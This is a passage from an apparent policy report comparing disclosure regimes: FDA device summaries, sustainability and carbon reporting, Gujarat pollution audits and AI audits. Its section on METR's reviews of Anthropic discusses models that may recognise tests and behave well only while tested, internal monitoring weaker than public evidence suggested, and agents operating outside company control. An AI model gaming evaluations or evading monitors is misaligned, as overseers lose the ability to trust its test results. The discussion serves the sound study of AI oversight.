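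The card would stay voluntary even if the FDA finalised the guidance, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations. Its set headings would show makers what to report more clearly than the broad principles of 2021 did, so the card might raise scores by more than 0.88 points. But makers with weak results or little testing could still leave the relevant lines blank.

The FDA could make the public record more comparable by adding a few required fields to the summary that eSTAR already generates, such as the number of patients and sites, the patients' ages and sexes, the sensitivity and specificity, and whether there was a clinical study. Makers could answer "not tested", but they could not delete the field. This would probably need a change to the federal rules on summaries. It would add little work for makers, who would already have the answers, and few of these facts are trade secrets. Without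 required fields in the public document, outsiders will learn only what each maker chooses to tell them, even if the regulator holds a complete file on every product.

Even if the FDA required the same fields from every maker, one tumour detector could be tested on easier cases than another. To make their results comparable, the FDA would also have to specify the kinds of tumour for which makers report results separately, or have both makers run their software on the same hidden set of scans. It could do this one disease at a time, starting with the conditions for which hospitals have the most products to choose from.

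## Did standards and mandates make sustainability reports comparable?

Sustainability reporting has gone through most of the stages that AI reporting might go through. Companies first described their environmental and social performance in their own words. Private groups then offered competing templates, and governments later made some of these compulsory. The templates have partly merged, and mandates have led companies to report more. But the standards still let companies choose between methods, and the choice can change a company's carbon figure severalfold. There is little direct evidence that mandates have made these figures comparable.

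### From rival templates to two main standards

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a non-profit organisation, published the first widely used sustainability reporting guidelines in 2000. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by an international body of financial regulators, added recommendations that covered only climate change. A year later the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit, issued separate measures for 77 industries, so two mining companies would report the same things as each other but different things from a bank.

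Companies could follow any of these, combine parts of several or ignore them all. According to ECGI's *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards*, a summary of work by the accounting researchers Christensen, Hail and Leuz, reports varied so widely without an agreed or compulsory standard that readers found them difficult to use and compare.

In 2021 the foundation that oversees international accounting standards created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to provide a common baseline. The ISSB took over SASB's standards and based its climate standard on the TCFD's recommendations. The TCFD disbanded in 2023, while GRI stayed independent. The EU wrote its own European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) and made them compulsory for companies covered by its reporting directive, the CSRD.

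| Framework | First published | What a company reports | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRI | 2000 | Its effects on the economy, the environment and people | Guidelines, later standards by topic |
| TCFD | 2017 | How climate change could affect its finances | 11 recommended disclosures |
| SASB | 2018 | Sustainability issues that could affect its finances | Measures for 77 industries |
| ISSB | 2023 | Sustainability issues that could affect its prospects | A general standard and a climate standard |
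| ESRS | 2023 | Both its own risks and its effects on the world | 12 standards |

The merger is incomplete because the frameworks give sustainability reports different purposes. Christensen, Hail and Leuz's *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* distinguishes two approaches by their goals and their tests of materiality, the rule for deciding whether a fact is important enough to report. Under the ISSB's test, a fact is material if it could influence investors' decisions. The EU's test, known as double materiality, also covers facts about the company's effects on people and the environment, even if those effects never cost the company anything.

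Suppose a chemical plant legally discharges waste that halves the catch of fishermen downstream. If the company expects no fine, lawsuit or lost sales, it could leave this out of a report for investors, but the EU's test would require it to report the harm. A hotel chain with many beach resorts may do little to raise sea levels but could lose a lot of money if they rise, so both tests would require it to report the danger.

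The two approaches overlap, since harm to other people can become a financial risk for the company once a government bans it or a court awards damages. But they can still produce different reports about the same company. An AI system card mainly describes what a model could do to other people, so a standard limited to the developer's own financial risks would leave out much of what safety researchers want to know.

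### How one company can report six carbon totals

Most companies calculate their carbon emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which allows choices that can change the total a great deal. These choices can make emissions hard to compare, even though a shared rulebook and a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, ought to make them easier to compare than most sustainability topics.

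It divides emissions into three scopes:

- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and lorries.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys.
- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product.

Suppose a company makes glass bottles at two plants. It wholly owns the first, which emits 60,000 tonnes a year from burning fuel and uses 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. The second is a joint venture, which emits 50,000 tonnes from fuel and uses 50,000 megawatt-hours. The company owns 40% of the joint venture and runs it from day to day. A partner owns the rest and controls the venture's finances.

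The company first has to choose a boundary, which determines how much of the joint plant it counts. Under operational control it counts the whole plant, because it runs the plant. Under equity share it counts 40%, its ownership share. Under financial control it counts none, because the partner controls the finances.

The company must then choose how to count emissions from electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, say 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which gives 40,000 tonnes for the first plant and 20,000 for the second. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. If both plants buy wind power certificates covering all their use, their scope 2 emissions under this method are zero, even though they still receive the same electricity from the grid.

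| Boundary | Share of joint plant counted | Scopes 1 and 2, location-based | Scopes 1 and 2, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 100% | 170,000 tonnes | 110,000 tonnes |
| Equity share | 40% | 128,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes |
| Financial control | 0% | 100,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes |

The highest total is almost three times the lowest, although the plants' actual emissions are the same. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. A competitor that wholly owns its plants and buys no certificates might emit 120,000 tonnes on every measure in the table. The bottle maker could then report about 40% more emissions than this competitor or half as much, and both figures would follow the Protocol.

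Including scope 3 makes a much larger difference. CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data, estimated in 2021 that scope 3 emissions average 11.4 times scopes 1 and 2 combined, according to *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*. If that ratio held for the bottle maker's emissions under operational control, its scope 3 emissions would be about 1.9 million tonnes and its total about 2.1 million, or 35 times the lowest figure in the table.

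Scope 3 figures are also less reliable, because the company has to get the data from other businesses or estimate it. A common method is to multiply what the company spends on a material by an industry average for emissions. If it spends €20 million on soda ash and the average is 1.5 kilograms per euro, it reports 30,000 tonnes. If it switches to a supplier with half the emissions at the same price, the estimate stays at 30,000 tonnes. Two companies that use this method with the same averages will have consistent figures, but differences between those figures mostly reflect how much each company spends.

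The ISSB's climate standard solves part of the problem. It requires companies to report the location-based figure for electricity and information about any relevant contracts, so they can no longer report only the lower figure. It also requires them to explain their boundary, but not to use the same one. Readers can allow for the difference if they check those explanations, but will probably miss it if they only copy the totals into a spreadsheet.

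### Voluntary climate reports favour the easy items

Before climate reporting became compulsory, many companies publicly supported the TCFD, and some investors took this as a sign that better information would follow. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold tested this by training a language model, ClimateBERT, to recognise climate disclosures and using it to analyse the reports of TCFD supporters. They concluded that the companies' support was "mostly cheap talk" and that they mainly reported non-material information.

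In a blog post about the paper, Bingler and colleagues explain that many supporters rearranged information they already had to fit the TCFD's headings, then chose the categories that required the least material disclosure. The TCFD's structure made this easy. A company can name the board committee that oversees climate risk in one sentence. Estimating how a higher carbon price would affect profits takes far more work, and the result could alarm investors.

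The study used a language model to measure what companies wrote, which cannot show whether a company that omitted a risk actually faced it. Some gaps may therefore have been justified. But the pattern fits the evidence on medical journals, where authors readily adopted CONSORT's flow diagram and often left out harder details. So a count of companies that "support" or "use" a framework is poor evidence of what they disclose.

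The same caution applies to recent signs that companies are converging on a few standards, because even if every company named the same standard, the bottle maker could still choose its boundary. In *Global sustainability reporting edges towards uniform standards, study finds*, Umesh (2026) reports that many large companies are moving towards the ISSB standards and the ESRS. In *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting*, O'Bannon (2026) describes research by three accounting bodies, which found progress in several areas but also that companies still use a mix of standards.

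### What mandates changed

#### The amount and usefulness of reporting

*The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence. An early version studied mandates that 25 countries introduced between 2000 and 2017, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. As disclosure theory would predict, more companies published ESG reports after a mandate, and the quality of reporting improved, especially among companies with poor ESG performance.

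Financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings also became more accurate and closer to one another. The later version of the study focuses on liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Liquidity tends to improve when traders worry less that the other party knows more than they do. Krueger and colleagues found that liquidity rose after mandates, and that it rose more for companies about which investors had less information beforehand.

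Liquidity improved most when a government institution imposed the mandate, when companies could not give an explanation instead of complying, and when informal institutions, such as social norms, put strong pressure on companies. The second finding is similar to what happened in clinical trial registries, where sponsors filled in required fields far more often than optional ones.

In 2023 Chile required only its largest companies to report under SASB's standards, so researchers could compare them with companies not yet covered. *Economic Consequences of Mandatory ESG Reporting* (2024) found that share prices reacted more strongly to the annual reports of companies using SASB, which suggests that the reports contained new information for investors. It found no effect on liquidity. This does not necessarily contradict the international results, because investors probably already knew Chile's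 largest companies well, so those companies had less to gain.

#### Comparability

None of these results shows that two companies' figures became comparable. Investors could learn more about every company from longer reports even if each company used its own method. The narrower spread in analysts' forecasts comes closest to measuring comparability, but the analysts were predicting earnings, not comparing emissions or injury rates. The review by Christensen and colleagues doesn't show comparability either, because it uses research in accounting, finance, economics and management to assess what a US mandate would probably do, rather than measuring the effects of one.

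Researchers could test comparability more directly by giving several companies' accountants the same plant records and asking each to calculate emissions under the same standard. If their answers differed by only 5%, readers could trust that a 20% gap between two real companies reflected a difference in emissions, but not if the answers ranged from 60,000 to 170,000 tonnes. Disagreement among ESG rating firms is a poor substitute for this test because the firms also disagree about what to measure.

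#### Behaviour

The best evidence that a mandate changed what companies did comes from the UK, which in 2013 required its listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares these companies with a control group elsewhere in Europe. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the control group's change from the British companies' change. If British emissions had fallen by 12% and the control group's by 4%, for example, the estimated effect would be a reduction of about 8 percentage points.

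The actual estimate was a fall in emissions of about 8% relative to the control group, with no significant change in gross margins. Earlier estimates were larger: a 2020 version of the paper by Downar and colleagues gave a reduction of 14–18%, depending on the specification, and a 9% rise in production costs that higher sales almost offset. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a reduction of about 16% from the same law. They found that companies achieved it through costly changes to their operations, so the fall was not just due to accounting.

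All of these estimates assume that, without the reporting rule, British companies would have changed at the same rate as the comparison companies. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, so researchers have to separate its effect from that of the reporting rule. The direction of the result seems fairly secure because two research teams found it, but its size is less certain. Krueger and colleagues also found, in an early version of their paper, that negative ESG incidents became less likely after mandates in other countries.

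An 8% cut is a large effect for a rule that only requires disclosure. For the invented bottle maker, it would be 13,600 of the 170,000 tonnes. Switching to market-based accounting would lower the reported total by 60,000 tonnes, more than four times as much, and anyone who judged the company by its headline figure could mistake that change in method for a real cut in emissions.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

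The ISSB cannot force anyone to use its standards, so their reach depends on national governments. By mid-2025, more than 30 countries and territories had adopted the standards or were moving towards doing so. *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA* (Umesh, 2026) reports that Asia Pacific is ahead of the rest of the world. *Australia’s first climate disclosures* (Kirkman, 2026) describes the first compulsory climate reports from Australian companies. Singapore opened a consultation on draft national standards in July. However, governments can change the standards when they adopt them. Australia made only climate reporting compulsory and left the rest of the ISSB's baseline voluntary.

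The EU's Omnibus I directive, by contrast, greatly reduced the number of companies that must report when it came into force in March 2026. The table shows the earlier thresholds, from Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*, and the new ones, from Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

| | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies that must report | Listed companies, and others that meet at least two of three tests: a €25 million balance sheet, €50 million in turnover, 250 employees | Only companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees |
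| Mandatory data points | The original ESRS | Over 60% fewer |
| All data points, including voluntary ones | The original ESRS | Over 70% fewer |

A company now has to report only if it exceeds both thresholds. A commodity trader with €5 billion in turnover and 300 employees would have had to report under the old rules but is exempt under the new ones, even if its business produces far more emissions than a retailer with 2,000 staff.

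The revised ESRS came into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years starting in 2027, though companies can use them a year early. According to 3BL Media's *What the Revised ESRS Mean for Double Materiality*, the double materiality test remains central to the standards. The EU therefore still asks companies to report their effects on the world, but it asks fewer companies and for less detail.

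The United States approved a federal climate reporting rule and then abandoned it before any company had to comply. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted the rule by three votes to two in March 2024 and suspended it a month later because of lawsuits. It stopped defending the rule in court in March 2025 and proposed repealing it entirely in May 2026 (SEC, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The agency does not appear to have taken a final vote on the repeal.

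California has gone further than the federal government, but a court has blocked much of its programme. A state law, SB 253, requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report on climate-related financial risks every two years. The state's detailed regulation took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), only four weeks before the first reports on scopes 1 and 2 were due.

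On 9 November, the day before that deadline, a federal appeals court allowed reporting on scopes 1 and 2 to proceed but blocked the scope 3 requirement and SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated a company's own emissions and those from its energy use as facts that California could require it to disclose for investors' benefit. The court applied a much stricter constitutional test to scope 3, which concerns other businesses, and found that data from suppliers or industry averages would not be accurate enough to justify the requirement.

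The court objected to SB 261 for a different reason. The judges unanimously thought the law would probably fail because it compelled companies to share "value-laden" judgements on a "politically fraught" subject, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). To write a climate risk report, a company must predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and judge how it should respond.

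This ruling was preliminary, and the lower court must now decide whether the scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, California probably won't be able to enforce any of the law for now. The distinction between facts and judgements could also matter for AI. On this reasoning, a US law requiring developers to publish test results would seem easier to defend than one requiring them to predict catastrophes, though a court might not see AI risk as politically contested in the same way.

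### The case for and against the cuts

Supporters of the cuts argue that detailed reporting costs companies too much for what readers gain from it. The SEC makes this argument against its own rule and adds that companies should report what is material to their business instead of following a uniform list. West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*, a report on state officials who support the repeal, gives an estimated saving of more than $7.9 billion for public companies.

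The European Commission expects the revised ESRS to cut costs by more than 30% per company, according to EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026). That is much less than the cut in mandatory data points, which is about 60%. If 100 data points used to cost €100, 40 would now cost about €70, raising the average cost per data point from €1 to €1.75. Either the Commission removed the cheaper data points, or much of the expense, such as deciding what is material and paying for an outside check, does not depend on the number of data points. Companies that no longer have to report will save far more.

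Critics of detailed rules also say that much of the data goes unread, which is plausible for a report with hundreds of items. But European readers still have to extract much of the data by hand, so low readership now would be weak evidence of how many people would use it once software could find it for them. *Revised ESRS become law*, from the organisation behind the XBRL format for digital reports, explains that EU advisers are still drafting the tags that would let software find the same item in every report.

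Opponents of the cuts argue that investors will lose information they can't get elsewhere. Chemnick (2026) reports in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* that public pension managers made this argument to the SEC. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies cannot easily question each one, and if only the cleaner companies volunteer their figures, the fund will underestimate the emissions of its whole portfolio.

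The EU has also stopped large companies from requiring smaller businesses in their value chain to provide more information than a new voluntary standard covers. This protects small suppliers from having to answer a different questionnaire for every customer, and common questions could make their answers more consistent. But large companies may rely more on industry averages for scope 3 emissions as a result, the kind of estimate the Californian court found too inaccurate.

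Having fewer data points does not necessarily make reports less comparable, since a company that answers 40 questions carefully may be easier to compare than one that answers 100 badly. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* reports that the EU has also dropped its planned standards for individual sectors and given companies wider rights to withhold information. These changes are more worrying. Sector standards could have required every glass maker, for example, to report emissions per tonne of glass with the same boundary. Investors most often need to compare companies in the same industry, so one such requirement would probably have helped them more than many of the remaining data points.

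## What do outside audits add to a disclosure?

A company can fill in every field of a standard form and still report false figures. An outside audit may catch them, but how much it helps depends on what the auditor checks, and people use "audit" to mean very different checks.

### Three kinds of check

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of 500 dangerous requests with all safeguards on, and concludes that the model is safe to release. An auditor could check only that the disclosure form is complete, much as the staff of ClinicalTrials.gov do with trial results. This makes disclosures more complete, and also more comparable if the form asks about the test setup, because readers can then see whether a competitor ran its test without safeguards.

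A more demanding auditor would check that the figures follow the stated method, by reading the logs or rerunning the test. If the model actually answered 30 of the 500 requests, the refusal rate was 94%. This check makes the figures more accurate. It also makes comparisons between companies that use the same method more reliable, since otherwise one of them could be adjusting its figures to look better. But it can't make figures from different methods comparable, even if honest auditors confirm both companies' figures.

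The auditor could also ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusion. Testing the model on requests written by the developer's staff may reveal little about how it would respond to an attacker who keeps trying for weeks, so an auditor could accept the 98% figure and still reject the claim that the model is safe. This is probably the most useful check for anyone deciding whether to trust a release. However, it usually does the least to make disclosures comparable, because each company argues from different evidence and auditors differ in how much evidence they demand.

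### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best causal evidence on auditing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and files the readings with the regulator in a fixed format. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this system, which the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

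Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors known for leniency won more business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but taking the required samples at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The rules looked strict, requiring auditors to renew their certificates every two years and barring them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certificates for a false report.

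The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements (back-checks) | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
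| Audits that falsely reported compliance | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges made the back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. For comparison, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the usual system without warning the auditors there. Those auditors had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average. Auditors in the reformed system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50 to 70% of the gap. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

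Plants in the reformed group then polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also had the most to lose from accurate readings, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The reform had no clear effect on completeness. About 70% of plants in the reformed group filed a report in each year, compared with 74% and then 64% under the usual system, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the reform did make the reports more comparable. Auditors had tended to place false readings just below the legal limit. If the limit is 100, a plant at 90 and another at 180 could both appear as 90. Truthful readings revealed the difference because every auditor measured the same pollutants by the same procedure. Honest auditors of two AI system cards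 would not start with a shared set of measurements and procedures.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. With a higher fee but no back-checks, auditors could take both the fee and a side payment. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, and an AI auditor can rerun a refusal test. The clearest limit for AI is that an auditor can't remeasure a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low.

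### Assurance of sustainability reports

In sustainability reporting, an audit is usually called assurance, and it can be limited or reasonable. For limited assurance, the assurer mostly interviews staff and looks for figures that don't make sense, such as emissions that fell by 20% while production rose. The assurer then states only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest the report is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the assurer also tests the company's controls and traces figures back to fuel bills and meter readings, then gives a positive opinion that the report is correct in all material respects. A reader who sees only the word "assured" could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. The EU requires limited assurance, and when it cut back its reporting rules in 2026, it dropped a plan to move to reasonable assurance.

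The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published a common standard for sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. It covers both limited and reasonable assurance and works with any reporting framework. Assurers who aren't accountants can use it if they follow comparable rules on ethics and quality. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so there is no record of its effects yet, except from early adopters.

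ISSA 5000 standardises how assurers check a report, not how companies calculate the figures in it. Even a perfect assurer could confirm either the lowest or the highest of the invented bottle maker's carbon totals, as long as the company stated its method and followed it.

It is hard to tell whether assured reports contain fewer errors, because corrections show only the errors that someone found. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied companies that corrected figures from earlier sustainability reports, and found such corrections more common where the company had paid for assurance. If two companies each make ten errors and only one has an assurer, who finds six, the assured company will look worse even though its report is better. The study's result suggests that assurers do find mistakes, though companies careful enough to hire an assurer may also be more willing to correct themselves.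 A firmer answer would need something like the Gujarat back-checks, with a second team remeasuring a random sample of assured and unassured figures.

### How much assurance does an AI audit give?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a light audit from a deep one. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor accepts less without checking and examines the whole company, including models that only its own staff use.

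- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and a view of risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

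No AI audit today can therefore rule out serious deception by the company. The assurance levels resemble the split between limited and reasonable assurance and would be useful for the same reason. But they grade the auditor's confidence, not the developer's method, so two developers could both pass at AAL-2 on quite different tests. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain work if the proposal were widely adopted, though the same is true of most people with the expertise to write it.

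An assurance level means little unless the auditor explains the conditions of the audit, and evaluators have often left them out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside bodies. Each report got 2 points for every subject it covered thoroughly, 1 for every subject it covered minimally and 0 for any it omitted.

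| Subject | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How | 1.15 |
| Whether anyone reviewed the work | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Twelve of the reports gave some account of the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. Thirteen reports said nothing about access, and 17 said nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Those 17 included all seven reports by outside evaluators, although conflicts of interest matter most when an evaluator claims to be independent. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports covered, so a low score doesn't mean that the evaluation was bad. A report could also get full marks on review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it.

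As a remedy, they suggest an audit card, a short set of headings for these facts that could go inside an existing system card. As a voluntary template, it would have the weaknesses that templates had in medicine. Outside evaluators seem to have improved since, at least in how they describe access.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviews are almost entirely the third kind of check, since METR mostly assesses whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusion rather than whether each figure is right.

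In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this, because the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey figures could all have been correct and still been too little evidence for the conclusion.

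The October 2026 review shows more of what an auditor can add. In its August risk report, Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. According to the report's contents list, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the harm if the company was wrong.

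Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They based the review only on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and those changes did not affect the conclusions.

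METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This agreement is short-lived, because each new model weakens the part of Anthropic's argument that relies on limited ability. Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 since July, and a reader can't assume that METR's opinion covers them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold, which would suit this case well.

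Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", because they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which matters because a model that knows it is being tested can behave well just for the test.

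Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that a sound model passes the alignment tests 99% of the time. If a misaligned model that recognises tests passes 90% of the time, the chance of misalignment after a pass is:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%

The developer has learned almost nothing from the pass. If the tests caught nine misaligned models in ten, the same pass would lower the chance that the model is misaligned to about 1.1%. A system card could report the same result in both cases, so the reader needs someone to judge how often the tests would miss a misaligned model.

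The withheld material mattered most for monitoring, the checks that Anthropic runs on what its models do inside the company. Examples in the internal report led METR to think that this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold those examples, since describing what the monitors miss could help someone evade them. But without the audit, even a careful outsider would have come away too optimistic about the monitoring, because the public version left out the evidence needed to correct that impression.

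### One assessor, four companies

None of this made Anthropic's report easier to compare with anyone else's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to the second kind of check but a weaker one to the third, since a reviewer can find an argument weak without having a standard measure to replace it.

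Auditors can also create some comparability by asking every company the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally, and whether those agents could come to operate outside the company's control. METR used the same process and sought the same kinds of access at all four, within a single month. The question, date and assessor therefore matched, which is not true of the four companies' system cards. The exercise was a pilot and did not include some major developers, such as xAI. But this approach is the most promising way for audits to improve comparability, because the companies don't first have to agree on a format.

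### Cost, secrecy, expertise and dependence

The reformed audit fee in Gujarat was almost double the market price, but the market price was low because it often paid for made-up reports. A cheap audit can be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have been sceptical. Large AI developers can afford a serious audit but small ones may not be able to, which is a good reason to reserve the deeper levels of audit for the most advanced companies, as Brundage and colleagues do.

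Secrecy is a harder problem. Companies can show auditors sensitive material on their own premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board or a regulator, but the public then has to trust the auditor. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, but it could still redact confidential information (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

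The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR therefore had much deeper access than in October, but much of the support for its verdict was missing from what the public saw. METR at least had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that right, readers could not have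 told whether the verdict was well supported.

An auditor can tell readers something useful about what they aren't seeing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, the company put the gain at less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate on the company's central estimate, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have passed it.

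The shortage of experts limits how far AI auditing can copy the Gujarat reform. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year and more volunteered than the researchers needed, so random assignment was easy. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and most of their staff will know people at the companies. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting small organisations combine their skills and creating a body to audit the auditors. These steps will take years, and expanding the field quickly could lower the quality of audits.

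*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because of its ties to the industry. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to decline the work, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The new terms, which came a month after the essay, answer part of this criticism by removing the veto. METR's published criticisms are also evidence that it has not been captured. But Anthropic still chose METR and can end the arrangement, and METR's independence has not yet been tested by a finding that would seriously threaten Anthropic's business.

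Some AI bills would require outside assessment, which would at least stop developers from opting out. Back-checks would be the easiest of the Gujarat measures to adopt without a law. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model and publish how often the results agreed. This would need only a few more experts, and it would give auditors a reason to be careful even while companies still choose them.

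## Do public scorecards change what organisations disclose?

Public scorecards rank companies on what they publish. They are easy to set up because the ranker needs only the companies' documents and a list of questions, whereas an auditor needs a company's permission to examine it from the inside. Several scorecards already cover AI developers.

A scorecard can change what an organisation discloses in two ways. The first is that readers may act on it. If a bank buys a model from the developer with the higher score, the developer that lost the sale has a reason to publish more. The second is that people in the ranked organisations care about their reputation. They don't want to come last, and they worry about what journalists, politicians or future employees will think, even if no customer looks at the ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on the second way.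 The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants its grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

### British universities and their missing trial results

The best evidence that a scorecard can help comes from British universities that had failed to post the results of their drug trials. Researchers at the University of Oxford run the TrialsTracker websites, one for the US trial registry and one for the European one. The US site, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials, ranks sponsors, and keeps a running total of the fines the government could have imposed. The European site shows which trials ended more than 12 months ago and whether their results are in the registry.

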